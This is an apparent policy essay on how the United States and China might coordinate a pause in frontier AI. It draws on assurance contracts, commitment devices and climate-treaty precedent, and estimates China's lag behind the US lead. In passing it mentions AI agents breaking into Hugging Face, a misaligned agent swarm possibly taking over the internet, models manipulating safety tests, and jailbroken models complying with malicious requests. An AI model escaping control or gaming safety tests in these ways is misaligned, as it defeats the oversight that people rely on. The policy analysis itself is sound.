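Simultaneous entry into force solves only the problem of starting the pause. Once the pause takes effect on 1 March, a country that secretly carries on can expect a payoff of 9 instead of 7. A court can enforce a property sale, but two great powers would have to rely on detecting violations and responding to them.

Assurance contracts apply the same idea to larger groups. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town that needs a six-foot dike to stop a flood. A resident who works on it alone loses 100. If everyone works, each gets 900, but one who stays at home while the others build gets 950. If the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people volunteer, nobody risks wasted effort, but a resident can still gain 50 by staying at home while the others build. If work will start only when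 everyone volunteers, a resident who stays at home prevents the dike from being built, so nobody can free ride.

Even then, the town may flood. If volunteering takes some small effort, such as walking to the town hall, anyone who expects a neighbor to stay at home will also stay at home. "Everyone volunteers" and "nobody volunteers" are both equilibria, just as mutual pausing and mutual racing are both consistent with the two promises. The contract makes it safe to volunteer if residents can trust the mayor to keep to the rule, but it gives them no reason to expect others to volunteer.

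A ratification threshold lets a treaty take effect before every country has joined. A treaty might require ratification by only eight of ten countries, for example, so that no single country has a veto. Ratification is public, so it is easy to see when the threshold has been met, but compliance afterwards is harder to observe. A threshold also allows free riding. In Tabarrok's model, when a contract needs fewer acceptances than there are people, exactly the required number accept and the rest benefit without contributing. An AI treaty would also have to name the United States and China as necessary parties, because eight ratifications without them would begin a pause only among countries that were not leading AI development.

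### Paying countries to sign

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract deals with the fear that others will refuse. An organizer promises that if too few people accept, those who did will get a bonus. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a person agrees to pay $80 towards something worth $100 to them. If the contract succeeds, they gain $20, and if it fails, they collect the bonus. When success requires everyone to accept, accepting is the best choice whatever the others do. The bonus can be tiny, and in equilibrium the organizer never pays it. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* that such bonuses worked in laboratory experiments with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas.

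A group of other countries might promise $1 billion to the United States or China if it signed a pause agreement and the other refused. Each would then do better by signing, whatever it expected the other to do. Both would have to trust the group to pay. Tabarrok assumes that somebody can enforce the contract, as with a lottery that must hand over its prizes.

The organizer also has to know roughly what success is worth to each party. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people's valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum. The most profitable contract then succeeds only about half the time in a large group, even if the good costs nothing to produce. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on LessWrong, gives this uncertainty as the main reason to doubt that the contracts can raise much money. A government that would rather race might also sign just to collect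 the bonus if it was sure that its rival would refuse. Similarly, in Tabarrok's model, when the price is higher than the benefit, one person too few accepts, so the contract fails and those who accepted collect the bonus. A signature would therefore no longer show that a country wanted the pause. The bonus also does not reduce the temptation to cheat once the pause has begun.

### Small steps and automatic replies

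Countries or companies can also limit what the first mover could lose. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, another LessWrong post, proposes that every frontier lab delay its next major release by two weeks. The minimum gap between releases would then grow by two weeks after each one, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. If one lab broke the schedule, the others could shorten their gaps again.

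The scheme depends on each lab seeing that the others have taken one step before it takes the next. Labs can easily check release dates, which are public, but these reveal little about training. A lab could delay a release while it kept building stronger models and using them for its own research. Small steps are also safe only if no lab can gain a decisive lead in a few weeks. If AI begins to speed up AI research sharply, a two-week delay could become a large concession.

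Kalai and colleagues study a more ambitious kind of commitment, one that responds to the other side's commitment. In their example, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse may hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, their lawyers cooperate, even though the couple faces the dilemma only once.

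This works because each lawyer responds to the other lawyer's type rather than their actions. If both sides promise "I will do what you do," they could both stop or both continue. Other rules about actions have no consistent outcome. For example, if two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. A rule that specifies a reply to every possible *rule* avoids both problems.

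Kalai and colleagues prove that every two-player game with a finite number of choices has a set of voluntary commitment devices that can support any feasible outcome in which each player expects at least the payoff it could guarantee itself. They call this a commitment folk theorem. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is one such outcome, but so is mutual defection, so the players still have to coordinate on which devices to choose.

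A political version might be a law that orders American labs to pause as soon as China has an equivalent law in force, with a matching law in China. Each government would have to be able to read the other's law and be confident that officials would carry it out. Publishing the laws would let each side read them, but a legislature could still repeal its law, and a ruling party could ignore it. Kalai and colleagues say that their devices are mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and they leave open what devices can achieve when the other side can only partly observe them. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to computer agents, which can be transparent to each other in a way that governments are not. These agents hold private information and can promise to reveal it if certain conditions are met.

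### Europe's offer to cut emissions further

The European Union made a conditional promise of this kind in 2007, when its leaders offered to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 30 percent below their 1990 level by 2020 as part of a global agreement. They committed to a cut of at least 20 percent whatever others did. According to a government answer in the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2007), the 30 percent offer depended on other developed countries making "comparable emission reductions" and on more advanced developing countries contributing "adequately". Neither condition, as worded there, included a figure.

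Other major industrial powers did not reciprocate the EU's conditional offer of deeper emissions cuts at the Copenhagen climate talks in December 2009. The next month, an informal European Commission paper concluded that the offers from the United States and Russia were insufficient, according to Reuters' *Conditions for EU to deepen CO2 cuts not met* (2010). EU officials were thus judging whether others had met a condition the EU itself had set. The EU still kept the offer open. Ed Miliband, then Britain's climate secretary, said the higher target "has always been and remains conditional on others showing similar ambition", as edie, an environmental news site, reported.

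By May 2010, the recession had made a 30 percent cut in emissions much cheaper. The environmental group Bellona (2010) reported a new estimate that it would cost €81 billion in 2020, compared with the €70 billion that the EU had expected two years earlier to pay for a 20 percent cut. But Germany, Poland, Italy and others opposed an immediate move to 30 percent, so the climate commissioner did not recommend one, and the target remained 20 percent. TerraDaily's *EU cools rhetoric on deeper unilateral emissions cuts* reported that the French minister Christian Estrosi also objected, but said the EU was ready for 30 percent if other major economies did something comparable.

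None of this proves that the offer was insincere in 2007. By 2010, however, a government that disliked the cost could support the offer and oppose the larger cut without contradicting itself. The EU's commitment to a 20 percent cut, which did not depend on others, survived the failure of the talks. A country that promised a modest slowdown in AI regardless of what its rival did, and a full pause if the rival joined, would likewise still be committed to the slowdown if the rival refused.

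### One pledge for everyone

Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2017), in *Global Carbon Pricing*, argue that climate negotiators should replace separate national pledges with a common commitment. They illustrate this with a game in which ten selfish players start with $10 each. Every dollar a player puts into a common pot is doubled and shared equally among all ten, so the contributor gets back 20 cents. In the first version, a referee makes everyone pay what they pledged. Each player does best by pledging nothing, so they all finish with $10.

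In the second version, the referee makes everyone pay the lowest pledge. If that is $4, each player pays $4, receives $8 and finishes with $14. A high pledge carries no risk, because nobody pays more than the least generous player pledged, and a player who pledges less than the others leaves everyone with less money, including themselves. Pledging the full $10 is therefore never worse than any other choice, and if everyone does it, all finish with $20.

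The players have the same motives in both versions, and the referee enforces the pledges in both, but only the second rule turns conditional offers into a definite result. If that rule were applied to AI, each country could name the longest pause it would accept, and both would stop for the shorter time. If the United States named 24 months and China six, both would stop for six. A country that wanted no pause could still name zero, but it could no longer use a vague condition to conceal its position.

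The method requires a single measure that everyone accepts as fair. Cramton and colleagues report that negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, considered at least ten formulas for sharing out emissions cuts and could not agree on one. Countries then chose their own targets, which ranged from a cut of 8 percent to an increase of 10 percent. The book's remedy is a minimum carbon price, a single number that applies to every country. AI has no obvious equivalent. The length of a pause is a single number, but the same six months is a different sacrifice for a leader than for a follower, and the two would still have to agree on which work to stop.

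There is also no referee to hold each side to its promise. Japan, Russia, Canada and New Zealand left the Kyoto arrangement after its first phase, which frustrated the countries that had kept their promises. Cramton and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which players see what the group has contributed and then choose again. Players are usually somewhat generous in the first round and less so in each later one, as they notice that others are taking advantage of them. Reviewing one another's separate pledges can therefore weaken cooperation instead of strengthening it.

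### A conditional walkout by laboratory staff

Under a 2026 proposal, individual researchers at AI companies would pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers across the frontier labs made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The suggested companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. The proposal was modelled on a moratorium in biology, in which scientists gave up work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

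The organizers would first survey researchers to find out what terms they might accept. They would then publish a running count of signers at each company under a label such as "Org. A", so that signers could see how close the threshold was without exposing themselves to their employers. Signing would be fairly safe until the threshold was reached, as in an assurance contract. After that, signers could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on some work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face consequences beyond losing their jobs.

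Anonymity makes it easier to sign but harder to trust the count. The organizers would have to confirm that each signer worked at a frontier lab, and the proposal includes no risk-free way to check a work email address. Nobody could compel signers to stop working. Some might sign because they expected the threshold never to be reached, which would repeat, on a smaller scale, the problem of promising to stop without expecting to have to. According to the proposal, even a failed pledge would be useful as evidence that the industry could not regulate itself.

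Early commenters doubted that a walkout would matter for long. One estimated that the labs least likely to take part were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would require their staff to walk out too. The commenter also suggested that progress might come to depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. A strike by researchers would also halt less of the work as AI takes over more of it.

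### A pact without trust

Wagman formerly chaired the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. She accepts that Washington and Beijing will not trust each other, and she does not expect them to agree on surveillance, censorship or military AI. She argues that they need to agree only on catastrophes that neither wants, such as losing control of a system that can copy itself or build its own successors.

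Under Wagman's plan, the two governments would agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a general limit on the pace of AI development. These signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or unusual increases in the use of computing power. If they showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified work would slow or stop before any model acquired that capability. The plan would combine a capability trigger with a reciprocal agreement, and would settle much of what counts as stopping, and when to stop, before either side had a particular model to protect.

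Perfect verification is impossible, so Wagman aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that complying is the better choice. In the worked prisoner's dilemma, a country that cheats on a pause gets 9 if nobody notices. Suppose that if the rival does notice, it resumes work in time and both get 5.6. Complying, which is worth 7, is then better only if the chance of detection is above 59 percent. An additional penalty for being caught worth 1.6, such as lost trade, would lower that threshold to 40 percent. If detection came too late for the rival to catch up, neither chance of detection would be high enough to make complying the better choice.

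The penalties are the harder part. Wagman's *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026) proposes a system modeled on the FATF, in which expert panels would review countries and companies, and those that failed to comply would face rising costs and lose market access. She calls an understanding between the United States and China essential but not sufficient, and wants a broader coalition such as the G20 to apply the pressure. Losing market access is a serious threat to a small economy, but the coalition would have to accept heavy losses of its own to impose that penalty on the United States or China.

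Others think any such pact is too much to ask for now. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the talks as an arms-control negotiation aimed at mutual commitments, and considers even agreed red lines too ambitious for the next phase. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke would settle for each side seeing what the other fears and how it is managing those risks. She also reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. The choice of warning signs could feed or ease that suspicion. Negotiators would also have to decide whether China must stop when the first American model reaches a threshold, or only when its own models do.

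## Can a country justify pausing when its rival does not?

Few people in the American debate think a country should pause if its rival does not. Amodei opposes a pause without China, and so does Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticizes Amodei's view of China but agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

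Most arguments for pausing unilaterally support a pause of a few months, but the moral argument could require a country to stop for as long as the danger lasts.

### The case for stopping first

The country with the strongest models will usually be the first to build a dangerous one. If its own programme is the largest near-term danger to its people, it can remove that danger by stopping, whatever its rival does. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an American company. Amodei wrote in September that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

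A rival a few months behind would soon build something equally dangerous, however, so the pause would only postpone the danger. The delay still helps if researchers use it well. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. But Gan assumes the follower learns only half as much from its own safety work as the leader does. A country that pauses for this reason should therefore publish what it learns, so that its rival can use it too.

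A pause by the leading country also slows its rival if the rival advances partly by copying the leader and is left with nothing new to copy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributes the strength of Chinese models partly to large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic uses this to argue for tighter controls, but the same reliance on distillation implies that an American pause would slow Chinese labs. In Gan's model, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, although that figure follows from the model's assumptions, not from measurement. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

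This effect fades as the follower closes the gap. After that, the follower advances through its own research, and Gan finds that it will overtake any slower leader unless the leader finishes first. This limits how long a country can safely pause alone, but it doesn't cancel the slowdown in the early months. A country could also get part of the benefit without pausing, by protecting its models better against copying.

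If a pause is shorter than the leader's lead, the leader may lose little, because it is still ahead when it resumes. But a smaller lead has drawbacks even if the rival never overtakes. Gan finds that even a slowdown that preserves the lead shortens the time the follower would later need to catch up. Anthropic argues that a close race would put companies under more pressure to release models without proper safety tests and make governments more reluctant to regulate them.

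How much a lost lead matters depends on whether being ahead at a particular moment is decisive. Anthropic thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest. In such a contest, a country can win back a few months of lost lead. But if the first country to reach some level of capability gains a permanent advantage, even a short pause at the wrong time could leave a country permanently behind.

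Stopping first might also persuade the rival to follow. A pause requires a country to give up more than a conditional promise does, so it gives the rival better evidence that a mutual pause is possible. This is part of why Lifland wants a pause during negotiations.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why a country can make a large sacrifice and still prove very little about its intentions. The paper discusses promises not to use AI against other countries, but its reasoning also applies to pauses. A sacrifice reveals a country's intentions only if a peaceful country is more willing to make it than an aggressive one. An aggressive country on its way to dominance has even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm, so it will make the sacrifice too. China might suspect that a three-month American pause was meant to lull it, or that secret work was continuing.

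A pause is harder to fake than most gestures of peaceful intent, because it erodes the lead that an aggressive country would need. But it can persuade a rival only if the rival can see that work has stopped. Even a rival that believes the pause might take advantage of it.

In the worked model's prisoner's dilemma, a mutual pause is worth 7 to each country, a mutual race 5.6 and pausing alone 3.6. By this rough estimate, pausing first is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 59 percent likely to follow. That assumes the country stays paused even if the rival refuses. If it can restart quickly, it risks much less and can justify pausing even when the rival is less likely to follow, which is a good reason to give the pause an expiry date.

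### The moral argument from imposed risk

The other arguments ask what a country would gain or lose by pausing. The moral argument concerns what it may do to other people:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a grave risk of death without their consent, unless they stand to gain enough to justify it.
2. A frontier AI programme exposes everyone to such a risk, including people in other countries who have no say in it.
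3. Another country's willingness to impose the same risk does not make it permissible.
4. A state should therefore stop its own programme, even if nobody else stops.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made a similar complaint about companies, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Coxon did not call for the United States to pause alone. But if the companies are wrong to take this gamble, a government that could stop them but does not is partly responsible.

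However, people might be safer if the leader's programme continued. Suppose a careless rival would have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it built the first superintelligence, and a careful leader would have a 25 percent chance. If one of them is certain to build it, everyone at risk has reason to prefer that the leader does. It is then hard to argue that the leader wrongs them by doing what they would all choose.

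A defender of the argument can reply that a government needs good evidence before relying on such numbers. Each competitor is likely to think itself the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, they create the race that each says it is trying to make safer. A deeper disagreement concerns responsibility. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist who is offered a job developing weapons and knows that a more zealous colleague will take it if he refuses. Williams used the case to argue against the view that only results matter, since people seem to have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

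That thought is less persuasive for a government than for the chemist. The chemist mainly sacrifices his own interests by refusing, while a government that pauses also risks the safety of citizens it has a duty to protect. The moral argument for pausing is therefore strongest when a country's programme adds to the total danger, and much weaker when the programme would replace a more dangerous one. Even then, the government owes the people it endangers a better justification than "someone else would have done it".

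### The case against stopping alone

Opponents reply that if the leading country pauses, the next one will reach dangerous capabilities first, and the world will be worse off if that country's developers are less careful. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese labs often publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, and anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards.

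In Gan's model, cautious domestic rules could increase the danger worldwide. When the follower is racing, a monthly ceiling on risk or a delay before labs can use new models in research lowers the leader's own probability of causing a catastrophe but raises the global probability. Both rules slow the leader most at high levels of capability, when the follower can catch up.

The evidence about carelessness is weaker than it looks. A model that obeys malicious users poses a different danger from one its developers can't control, and the Hugging Face incident happened at a company with relatively strong safeguards against misuse. Anthropic also competes with the labs it criticizes, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Still, none of this suggests that Chinese labs are better at keeping control of their models,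 and outsiders find it harder to judge labs that publish fewer tests. A government would need some positive reason to trust its rival's precautions before it could dismiss this worry.

A lead may also be more useful later. A country can use it to slow down when models are most dangerous, or as bargaining power, but it can use each month of the lead only once, so it should save the lead for later. In Gan's model, three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability range, which takes only the last three months of an 18-month sprint, so a month of extra caution would do far more good there than at the start. Anthropic hopes tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

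A government that saves its lead for a later pause may never use it. When the dangerous stage arrives, each month of lead will also be worth more to a country that wants to win, so the people who argued for delaying the pause can make the same argument with more at stake. Nobody knows exactly when that stage will begin. A follower that is far behind may also refuse a freeze that would keep it behind permanently. A country could address some of these problems by passing a law in advance that requires a pause once AI systems reach a specified capability.

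A third worry is that the rival will exploit its new advantage. If advanced AI quickly translates into military or economic power, a country that stops building it becomes more vulnerable to a rival that continues. Anthropic expects that a government with a new AI capability, such as coordinating swarms of drones, could deploy it within weeks. It also points out that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited plans by Alibaba's chief executive to pursue superintelligence with investments of more than $53 billion.

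Bauschard thinks people assert this danger more than they demonstrate it. They rarely specify which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be or how long it would last, and they don't explain how a slightly better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

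This is a good answer to the fear that China would dominate the world after a few months in the lead, but it is less convincing about smaller harms. A temporary advantage in cyberattacks could do great damage without leading to domination, and Bauschard also wants democracies to keep enough capability to deter aggression. A country that pauses can still use its existing models for defense, which may be enough for three months but probably not for three years.

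A pause can last only as long as politicians support it. Every impressive Chinese release would give the pause's opponents new evidence that it was failing. If they forced the country to resume development early, it would have lost part of its lead for little gain in safety. According to Qi, Johnson thinks AI companies can regulate themselves, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants labs held accountable but also wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

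The public may be more cautious. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe, and about 60 percent of respondents supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. But these figures don't measure how many people would support an American pause while China continued, or would still support it after China took the lead. A short pause with a fixed end would be easier to sustain, because opponents would have less time to build a case against it.

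### If anyone builds it, everyone dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute titled their 2025 book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If this is literally true, most of the case against pausing alone fails. A country has no reason to protect its lead in a race that would kill the winner, and a careful developer would be no safer than a careless one. By pausing, the country would lose only the benefits it would have gained from AI before superintelligence was built.

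But stopping does not save anyone by itself. If the United States pauses and China is certain to build a superintelligence two years later than the Americans would have, everyone dies two years later. Two more years of life for billions of people are worth a great deal, but anyone will survive beyond them only if something changes during the delay. China might become convinced of the danger, the two countries might reach an agreement, or somebody might discover how to build the technology safely, which would make the original claim false. If there is a 10 percent chance of such a change each year, a two-year delay gives humanity a 19 percent chance of survival, compared with none if the United States builds first.

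On this view, an American pause could be justified even if China seemed very unlikely to join. It would be less valuable if China responded by speeding up, and more valuable if Chinese labs depended heavily on American progress.

The answer depends largely on how certain a country is that its rival will keep racing. In the worked model, if the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent however many countries race, a country that is certain its rival will never stop should still race. But it should pause if it sees even a 5 percent chance that doing so would persuade its rival to pause too, because at that level of risk racing is worth only 0.3 more than pausing alone, while a mutual pause is worth 7.

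### Slowing down at home while holding the rival back

Amodei supports a position between pausing alone and racing. American companies would slow down while the US government kept advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and acted against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers. Reuters reported that he considers this kind of slowdown more realistic than a global pause. He expects democracies to adopt controls that also constrain China, and he expects China to limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party.

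A leader can justify slowing down if the follower is moving more slowly too. Gan finds that cutting the follower's own research or its access to the leader's ideas lengthens the time the follower needs to catch up. The leader can use that extra time for safety.

Beijing will probably see American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. Other Chinese experts told Qi that the Americans who want to slow down and those who don't are both trying to contain China. They can point to American policy since 2022, which the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes as supporting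 US companies' pursuit of AGI while using export controls to slow China's progress.

It is also unclear how much the restrictions delay China's AI labs. The security researcher Muhammad Amir notes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that within a year of tighter US controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing advanced chips that the controls should have prevented. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China can make good chips but not yet nearly enough of them, so the controls probably slow its labs without stopping them.

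Whether the policy amounts to restraint or competition depends on how the leader uses the time it gains. If export controls give the United States an extra six months and its labs spend them on safety, the country has shown restraint, though it has also imposed part of the burden on its rival. If the labs keep developing AI at full speed, the policy is ordinary competition. Anthropic's 2028 paper is closer to competition, since its main aim is a larger American lead and safety talks are an added benefit. Amodei's essays propose more restraint, but the controls would take effect whether or not American companies did their part.

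The same policy could also make a mutual pause harder to reach. Washington could offer to ease its controls as part of a deal. But China has less reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to hold it back anyway, and it may doubt that the restrictions would end if it agreed to pause.

### Restraint as reassurance against preventive war

Patell and Guest give a different reason for restraint. A rival that expects the United States to gain overwhelming power through AI might attack before that happens, even at the risk of nuclear war. If the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival, they would have less reason to attack, and Americans would be safer. Patell and Guest do not claim that AI can provide such power, and their argument requires only that rivals fear it will.

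This strategy would require the United States to give up the option of using AI to destroy or subjugate another country, but not to pause AI development. The United States could follow it and still build the most powerful AI in the world. Patell and Guest's paper does not cover the option of forgoing superintelligence.

Making that promise believable is very difficult. It has to hold when the United States is far stronger than it is now, and a penalty that would deter it today might then seem trivial. American leaders and their aims may also change, so even a sincere promise might not bind the next government. Patell and Guest consider several ways round this:

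- The United States could stake its reputation on a public promise. A country with overwhelming power might not care much about its reputation.
- It could place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke the promise. They would have to be worth more than anything it could gain by breaking it.
- It could build AI systems that cannot or will not help to threaten another country's survival. Rivals would have to verify this for every known system, and also be confident that there were no secret ones.

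A more modest measure would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave. Future officials could remove this language, but including it would still be some evidence of American intentions.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful if China doubts that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the one to gain it, or that Washington would use it to destroy China. Partial reassurance could then be enough to prevent an attack, and it would not have to last forever if China expected to catch up.

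Some Americans will object that a unilateral pause is a concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that its purpose is to protect the United States, which sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory during the Cold War. Their reply is sound if a preventive attack is a substantial danger, but researchers disagree widely about how likely one is.

A verified pause could reassure a frightened rival more directly than any promise about how the United States would use its power, because it would stop that power from growing. The pause would have to cover private companies as well as government laboratories. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's lab, as an extension of American state power. An unverified pause might not reassure anyone, and any reassurance would end as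 soon as development resumed. China could also take the lead during a pause, leaving the United States to fear for its own survival.

### When each side of the argument holds

Some kinds of restraint make sense whatever a rival does. Amir's examples are requiring a human to authorize lethal force and keeping a direct line open for crises, since a country whose weapons escalate by themselves is a danger to itself. He contrasts these with a freeze on AI development, which he thinks will fail as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating. But a pause can belong in the same group as his examples if a country's own programme endangers it enough. Whether it does depends on several judgments:

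| Judgment | Stopping alone is easier to justify if | Continuing is easier to justify if |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | The country's own programme adds much of the risk. | The rival would soon create the same risk, with fewer precautions. |
| Length of the pause | It ends before the rival can catch up. | It has no end date, or the lead is very small. |
| Use of the time | Safety researchers can make good use of it now. | The same months would be worth much more later. |
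| The rival's response | The rival slows down, or there is a fair chance that it will follow. | The rival speeds up or exploits the pause. |
| The rival's victory | The country could live with it. | It would be almost as bad as a catastrophe. |

A country does not need every answer in the left-hand column to justify a pause. If its own next model is dangerous enough, a short pause can be right even if the rival never follows. If the pause has no end date, the rival will probably take the lead, so how the rival responds and what would happen if it won matter much more.

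The moral argument, that it is wrong to impose a grave risk, depends least on what the rival does, but it still requires the premise in the first row, that the programme imposes such a risk. Much of the disagreement between Coxon and Amodei is about that premise. Amodei believes that careful developers can build AI safely and that the risk is therefore worth taking, while Coxon believes that the leading companies are not careful enough to take it.

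## How long can the leading country pause before it is overtaken?

The seven-month American lead that Finke uses for planning comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines many tests into one score for each model. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model released by then and calculates how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. In data up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

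Part of that range comes from the timing of releases. The gap grows by a day every day until a stronger Chinese model appears, and then it drops. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

### Why estimates of the lead differ

Other estimates range from about three to ten months, and much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so private tests probably measure general ability better.

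They are also harder for outsiders to check. A US government evaluation in May 2026, which relied partly on private tests, put Chinese models about eight months behind. In the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter took this to mean that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks. The commenter also said that the US government was reporting American wins on tests that only it could run, and that it would not be surprising if a Chinese evaluation found the opposite.

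Estimates also cover different models and periods. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so many people use the gap between open and closed models to estimate the gap between the countries. The open-closed gap has averaged four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute puts China's best open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found a gap of 3.4 months in June 2026 on a single composite index. In November, the writer Dan Wang estimated a gap of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

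Most of these figures fall between four and nine months, and the more recent ones tend to be lower. The figures compare released models, so they exclude any that a lab keeps for its own use.

### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of the country's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, and inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's sales figures. The buildings in operation have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000.

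Horinger had about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November 2026, puts the site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers the figure to 5.5 percent.

The size of a country's largest site matters most for a very large training run, but its total capacity also determines how many experiments it can run and customers it can serve. The gap in total capacity is smaller. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine times.

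Worldwide AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, growing seven- to ninefold takes 20 to 22 months. China's models are therefore much closer to the American frontier than its computing power alone would suggest. Efficient engineering may explain some of this, and copying probably explains some too.

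### Raw lead and catch-up time

The figures for models measure the raw lead, which is how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Someone planning a pause needs to know the catch-up time, which is how many months the follower would need to reach a leader that has paused. The two are equal only if the follower keeps progressing at the same speed after the leader pauses.

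*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that catching up would take about a year because a pause would leave Chinese companies with less to copy.

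Gan turns this argument into a formula. Let G be the gap in capability between the two countries. Each month the follower gains a fixed amount, *a*, from its own research. It also gains δG from diffusion, its progress from copying or learning from the leader, where δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the leader stops when the gap is G₀:

1. The gap now shrinks by *a* + δG a month. The follower's own research closes the same amount every month, but diffusion closes less and less because the follower has less left to learn.
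2. After *t* months, the remaining gap is (G₀ + *a*/δ)e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.
3. This reaches zero after T = ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where *u* = δG₀/*a*. The ratio *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.
4. If the follower was keeping pace before the pause, the raw lead was G₀/(*a* + δG₀) months. Dividing T by this gives (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

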